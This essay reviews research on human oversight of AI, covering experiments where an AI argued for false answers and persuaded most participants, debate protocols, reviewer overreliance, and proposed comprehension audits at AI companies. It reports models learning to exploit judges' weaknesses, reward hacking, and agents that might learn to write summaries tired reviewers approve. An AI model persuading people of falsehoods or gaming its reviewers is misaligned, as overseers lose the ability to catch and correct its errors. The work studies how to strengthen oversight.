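Knowing the answer gave people some protection. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from their four experiments, using only those in which the AI's record didn't determine whether it was now arguing for a true or a false answer. Among people who started with the right answer, the AI persuaded an estimated 82 percent of those who were 50 percent confident and 60 percent of those who were 90 percent confident. Among people who started with a wrong answer, the estimates were 83 and 77 percent. So if fewer people know a subject well,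 more people may fall for a wrong answer even if they read it carefully. However, students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade. Few claimed advanced knowledge, so this is weak evidence about real experts.

Some false claims were also hard for the AI to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, since it doubles once more after that. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it gave up and admitted the right answer in 54 percent of conversations. But reviewers can't count on such admissions. A newer model in the fourth experiment never gave up in its 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped some of the questions whose false answers were hardest to defend, but the older model had sometimes given up on the remaining questions too.

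These students weren't paid for correct answers and may have cared less about being right than a professional reviewer would. The AI was also misleading them on purpose. Jones and colleagues suggest that an AI might be even more persuasive when it makes an unintentional mistake, because it can choose which answer to argue for.

### What reviewers know that the AI doesn't

A reviewer who questions an AI at length, or looks up its claims, might catch more errors. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

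Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found a less encouraging pattern. On factual exam questions, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. But the result also fits a strategy that involves no cross-examination, in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model says. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers, and the model is right on a share *a* of the rest, this strategy gives

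accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right 75 percent of the time on every kind of question. Someone who knows a fifth of the answers and accepts the model's answer on the rest gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80 percent right, which beats the model without judging any of its arguments. Someone who knows only a twentieth gets 76 percent. This advantage shrinks if people learn less, and it disappears if the model comes to know everything they know.

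Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. In both, the AI answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

The first study had 192 participants, who each answered four questions. Their accuracy rose from 55 percent before they talked to the AI to 71 percent afterwards. They would have done slightly better by accepting the AI's answer every time. Half of them also read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made no clear difference overall, but in an unplanned comparison it helped on the questions the AI got wrong.

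In 72 cases, a person correctly answered a question that the AI had earlier got wrong. In 40 of them, the person had noticed the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. These are real checks, but Recchia and colleagues warn that they would fail against an AI whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

The second study gave reviewers far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each assessed the AI's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also got a list, written by the AI, of points to look up. Reviewers with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it 74 percent. After their research, reviewers were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, even when they earned $15 for each correct judgment. They may have taken support for any part of an answer as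 support for its conclusion.

Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answers and averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106, while two scored only 50 and 58 percent. Seeing the AI's answer may have brought good researchers' scores down to the AI's level and weak researchers' scores up to it. This is only weak evidence, because the group had just ten people and wasn't part of the random assignment. If it holds, an organisation loses most by showing the AI's answer to its best reviewers.

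Hiding an AI's answer from reviewers may not be enough because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, reviewers can often guess it. Someone assessing whether a capable AI system is safe may already expect the answer to be yes, because the system is usually right about other things.

### When checking is easier than producing

People who are more optimistic about oversight argue that a reviewer doesn't need to be able to do the work. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Similarly, a manager can see that a program crashes without being able to write it, and the proof checker Lean can certify a proof that nobody understands.

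Reviewers have no such shortcut for other work. To check the verdict "insufficient evidence" on the sports drink, Ines has to compare the people in the trial with the people in the claim, which is the same work it takes to produce the verdict. Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Sinha and colleagues (2025) in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, although they could write a correct one from scratch.

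AI can also help with checking. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a model. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. The method still depended on reviewers who understood code and could judge which criticisms were sound.

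*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts. When the AI was right, people who saw its verdict with evidence and reasoning were right 86 percent of the time. But they tended to accept the verdict when it was wrong, too. People who saw only search results didn't have this problem, but they did no better than people without help.

### Debates with human judges

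In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one. A judge who could never have found an error in a long argument alone might still recognise it once the opposing system pointed it out.

Early experiments with debate were promising. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing from a single adviser. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time. But the debaters in both studies could show the judge genuine quotations from the story. The judges could have understood the full story if they had been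 given it, whereas someone overseeing advanced AI may not have the expertise to understand the evidence at all.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates without a hidden text. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

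| What the judge had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise after the debate is statistically significant, but some of it may be a return to the average, because the judges started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, and that many people could plausibly score 57.6 percent by luck. The best evidence that debate helps comes from another group, who read a debate and then discussed it with other people. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent after they read the debate, and the discussion did not raise it further. Across both groups, accuracy after reading the debates was about 61 percent, which luck is unlikely to explain.

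Even 61 percent accuracy is poor for a reviewer. But people who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, so an organisation could act on confident judgements and send the rest to a specialist.

The comparison with a single adviser also favors debate more than everyday use would, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Such an adviser is no use to someone who simply accepts its advice, whereas the AI in Recchia's studies was right 75 percent of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that had chosen its own answer, and the experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't show this either. In the fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity*, people who read a debate did no better than people without help, perhaps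 because they ignored the debate.

### A better verdict, or the reasons too?

One of Carro and colleagues' tests comes close to showing whether judges learned anything they could use elsewhere. Some judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, a judge might read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research, and then have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners carried passengers could work out the answer.

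These people got 58.4 percent right, compared with 50.6 percent on the first question before the debate, but the difference could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because this group did about as well as people who answered the question they had read about. But the true gap between the two groups could be as much as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, so the result doesn't settle whether the benefit transfers. Even a clear gain would show only that people had learned a general fact and could apply it. No judge in these experiments had to explain why the losing side was wrong, and none were tested weeks later.

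A reviewer deciding whether to approve a single piece of work only needs to reach the correct verdict. If a hospital rejects a faulty treatment plan, it has protected the patient even if the reviewer could not explain the fault. The same might seem true of AI training, where raters only have to choose the better answer often enough.

When raters' judgments are used to train an AI, the kind of mistakes they make matters as well as the number. Suppose two raters each judge 90 of 100 pairs of answers correctly. One makes ten unrelated mistakes, whose effects on the AI partly cancel out. The other makes all ten by choosing answers that cite impressive studies that don't support them, which teaches the AI to cite such studies. A rater who understands why a study has to match the claim is less likely to make that mistake repeatedly.

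Debate may reduce this problem, since an opponent has a reason to point out the bad citation. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments that used debate to train models, with AI systems as judges. In one, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly) than a standard method did. In the other, the models got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit their judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a case for the safety of debate training that assumes the judge's verdicts are trustworthy. The case also requires a way to handle obfuscated arguments, which are so long or tangled that even an honest opponent can't find the flaw.

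Someone also has to find out whether an oversight method works. Carro and colleagues needed to know the answers beforehand to calculate that 57.6 percent of their judges were right. Researchers can't measure accuracy this way on questions that nobody can answer independently, so they have to test the method on easier questions and assume that it works as well on harder ones. Only people who know why the method worked on the easier questions can judge whether that assumption is safe, so some people must grasp the reasons even if most reviewers supply only verdicts.

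## How could organisations keep reviewers' understanding?

AI companies already face this problem, because AI now writes most of their new code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review had become a bottleneck. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites figures of 80 percent for OpenAI and 75 percent for Google.

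Google says that its engineers approve this code, but people can approve code without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another had produced. These are individual views, but the amount of work to review makes them believable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day that its researchers work. A researcher who only reviewed would have to work more than three times as fast as people could have produced that output.

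Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks on their own. The developers put much of their effort into working out a plan with the agent at the start and splitting the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Afterwards, many assumed it had followed the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the changes. Some trusted the agent in areas they knew little about, where they were least able to check its work.

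A company can't ensure understanding just by ordering people to read the code. One of the 17 developers interviewed read every line because colleagues would later need someone who knew exactly how the code worked. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers gave agents fairly small tasks.

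### How much does a reviewer need to understand?

The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing some AI systems be able to understand them, but doesn't specify how well. Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, notice when something is wrong, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the systems too much, interpret the output correctly, and override it.

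Most of this concerns the AI system rather than the subject it deals with. A teacher might know that a marking program struggles with unusual answers, but not know why a particular chemistry answer deserves full marks. Article 14 also wouldn't apply to most of the code described above, because writing software for an AI company isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

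Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to say what a reviewer must understand. They define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least that a person in a given job must understand for their oversight to mean anything. It consists of three abilities, and they argue that being good at one can't make up for lacking another. Suppose Ines now has a job approving an AI's verdicts on health claims. She would need to:

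- find flaws in a verdict that reads well, for example by noticing that a trial studied only athletes
- rebuild the reasoning herself, without the AI and under time pressure
- recognise when the evidence is too thin or the stakes too high for her to decide, and pass the case to someone else

She wouldn't need to be able to do the AI's whole job. Similarly, Lin and colleagues expect programmers to know what must stay true for a program to work and how it could fail, but not to memorise the language's grammar. They suggest testing this without AI, for example by asking programmers to diagnose planted bugs, or doctors to review patient records that contain deliberate errors. If people fail, the organisation should narrow their role, give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it, or redesign the tool so that its users do more of the reasoning.

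Lin and colleagues call this a threshold because they think oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls too low. They offer no measurements of such a collapse, but simple arithmetic shows how a steep fall could happen. Suppose that tracing a fault takes five steps, and a reviewer gets each one right with probability *p*. The chance of tracing the fault is

*p*⁵

This is 59 percent when *p* is 0.9, 17 percent when it is 0.7, and 3 percent when it is 0.5. A modest loss of skill can therefore greatly reduce a reviewer's chances. But the curve has no natural cut-off, so each organisation would have to choose a pass mark based on how much harm a missed fault could do.

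### Examining the people who approved the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose enforcing such a standard at AI companies through what they call a comprehension audit. Auditors with technical expertise, ideally from outside the company, choose a piece of work such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. Hundreds of AI agents may have carried it out. The auditors study the work and then, at short notice, call in the people who directed it and accepted the results.

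The meeting is like a doctoral oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to answer questions. How much they must understand depends on the topic.

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
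| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour |

The last row is there because nobody fully understands why large AI models behave as they do, and the auditors don't expect a team to know more than the rest of the field.

A team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. One critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. The same pause applies if a team doesn't turn up in time. If failures continue, the team's unit loses its authority to release anything and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for a poor result.

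The auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Seventeen random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail, but only a 58 percent chance if one contribution in twenty would. Random audits can therefore reveal widespread ignorance but are likely to miss a single dangerous change that nobody understood. Bodkin and colleagues suggest also auditing work that appears to have had little human attention.

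One such sign is how much reviewers write. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 collections of code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months up to June 2026. In the later period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. AI probably wrote some of those other changes too, since it doesn't always leave traces.

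Reviewers may not be writing fewer comments, however. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If comments per line fell to 46 percent, the number of comments on that person's code would be

2.83 × 0.46 = 1.3 times the earlier number

This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers were spreading about the same effort over far more code. Fewer comments per line don't prove that reviewers understood less, since an automated reviewer may already have removed the obvious mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and treat such figures only as hints about where to look.

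### Would the audits work?

The meetings themselves would take little time by a large company's standards. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. But a failure in the pilot wouldn't stop a release, so the estimate doesn't include release delays, which would probably be the greatest burden on a company. Competing companies would have a reason to weaken the rules, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access would have a reason to pass its teams. Bodkin and colleagues' strongest safeguard is a legal requirement to use outside auditors whom the company doesn't choose.

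A team might also learn its own code the night before the audit. Engelhardt is happy for his students to do this, since they end up understanding their simulations. Bodkin and colleagues object because they want to know whether anyone on the team understood the work when the team approved it. A team that crams for one audit may still not understand the fifty other changes it approved that month. The short notice and follow-up questions should make cramming harder, and team members must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

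No single person understands everything in a large project, so Bodkin and colleagues require only that someone on the team can answer each important question. This is reasonable, but the team can still miss faults that can be seen only by combining what two people know. One person may know that a program discards incomplete patient records, while another knows that the analysis treats the remaining patients as typical. Each can answer questions about their own part, but neither may see that the result is biased. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly argues that a group understands an answer in a shared archive only if people can connect it with what they know. An auditor could test whether people make these connections by asking questions that no one can answer from their own part alone.

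Under the proposed marking scheme, a team that ran a flawed experiment could still pass by explaining it well, because errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of understanding.

Nobody has shown that these audits lead people to catch more faults, and this is the most important missing evidence. The pilot wouldn't show it either. It would measure costs and whether auditors agree with each other, but if they found few gaps in staff's understanding, either the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to reveal that they didn't.

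The nearest evidence comes from two experiments, reported by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 1996, in which students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. People who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors from relying on it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore expect that the prospect of an audit will make staff try harder to understand their work. But the experiments compared people who felt accountable with people who didn't, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. The experiments also measured checking, which does little good if a reviewer doesn't know what to look for.

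A better test would randomly assign which teams face audits. Researchers could plant harmless faults in both groups' AI-written code and count how many each group caught before release. If teams without audits caught half the faults, detecting a rise to 60 percent among audited teams would take about 390 planted faults per group, and more if teams differed a lot in skill.

### Changing the reviewer's job

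An audit can reveal that people don't understand their work, but it doesn't give them the time or practice they need to understand it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies design agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. An agent that keeps asking for permission trains people to click "approve" without reading. It also produces plans, logs and code faster than anyone can follow, while the people in charge get less practice at the task.

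Mitchell and colleagues warn that the problem could reinforce itself if a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its agents on them. The agents may then learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. The researchers haven't measured this risk in a real system.

They sort possible remedies into six kinds.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Make people think first | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's |
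| Ask for fewer decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together |
| Monitor the reviewing | Managers plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them |
| Keep up skills | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Limit fatigue | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Remove bad incentives | The reviewer doesn't gain from approving the work |

Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and no one has tested the whole set on people who supervise agents. The first, committing to an answer before seeing the AI's, reduced overreliance in one of Buçinca and colleagues' experiments but not in a later one. Lin and colleagues say that people in a hurry may type anything to get past a prompt that asks them to think. They suggest using such prompts only for new, uncertain or high-stakes work.

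*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for asking reviewers to make fewer decisions. It reports workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. These are opinions, though, and don't show which approach catches more mistakes.

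Planting errors in the AI's output looks like the most useful remedy, because it measures how well reviewers do their job. The share they catch depends on how much they check and how well they spot errors when they do. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70 percent, but their true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. To find out why the reviewer missed the other six, a manager could tell them which outputs contain those errors. A reviewer who can then find the errors probably hadn't checked enough, while one who still can't probably lacks the understanding to spot them.

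Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone has to remove them afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use it to judge performance, reviewers may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better.

### Leaving the checking to machines

All of these proposals take people's time, and the amount of AI work is growing much faster than the number of people who could review it. The alternative is to let machines do the checking and stop expecting anyone to understand the code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything they wanted, they could treat the code as "a complete black box". When their requirements changed, they would update the tests and have the AI write the program again.

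This is a good answer for some programs. A program that sorts a list is correct if its output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. Once a proof checker has confirmed that the program always meets both conditions, nobody needs to know how it works. But someone needs to know that both conditions are necessary, because a program that always returns an empty list meets the condition that the output is in order. Even with the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people had to confirm that the formal statement matched what mathematicians meant by the hypothesis.

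Writing down what makes a judgement correct is much harder. Suppose a company wants a program that assesses health claims. It specifies that when the people in a trial differ in a relevant way from the people in the claim, the program must return "insufficient evidence". A program that returned "insufficient evidence" for every claim would pass a thousand tests of this rule, and a machine-checked proof could correctly show that it meets the specification. Tom would notice that the specification has no rule for when to accept a claim. He would also ask who decides which differences are relevant, since a proof checker can't.

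Where no complete specification exists, AI reviewers can look for mistakes. Anthropic estimates that if its automated reviewer had read every change to its code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, all of which the company's engineers had missed. But the estimate doesn't show how many bugs people catch that the AI would miss.

Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss

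0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent

If two AI reviewers each miss 30 percent of faults and have the same blind spots, together they will still miss 30 percent. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on similar data, may well share blind spots. One of the developers ran the same prompt through two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. Someone has to test the reviewers on faults that people already understand to know how far to trust that agreement.

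Bodkin and colleagues don't accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding unless there is a strong case that it is safe. People who prefer machine checking could reply that human reviewers haven't met that standard either, and experiments on reviewers' accuracy support them. The two approaches can be combined, though. If a proof checker has verified code against a complete specification, a company could require deep understanding of the specification instead of the code. Auditors would then ask why each condition is there and what could still go wrong if a program met them all. But no specification can settle whether an experiment's results support its conclusion, so people who accept the conclusion would still have to be able to defend it.

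People also need some understanding to decide what to do next. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term "cognitive debt" for what builds up when AI speeds up development so much that people lose track of how their software works. He cites Geoffrey Litt's advice to understand the code well enough to keep taking part in the work. People may not notice what they have lost track of while the tests pass, and may find out only when something fails that nobody thought to test. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".
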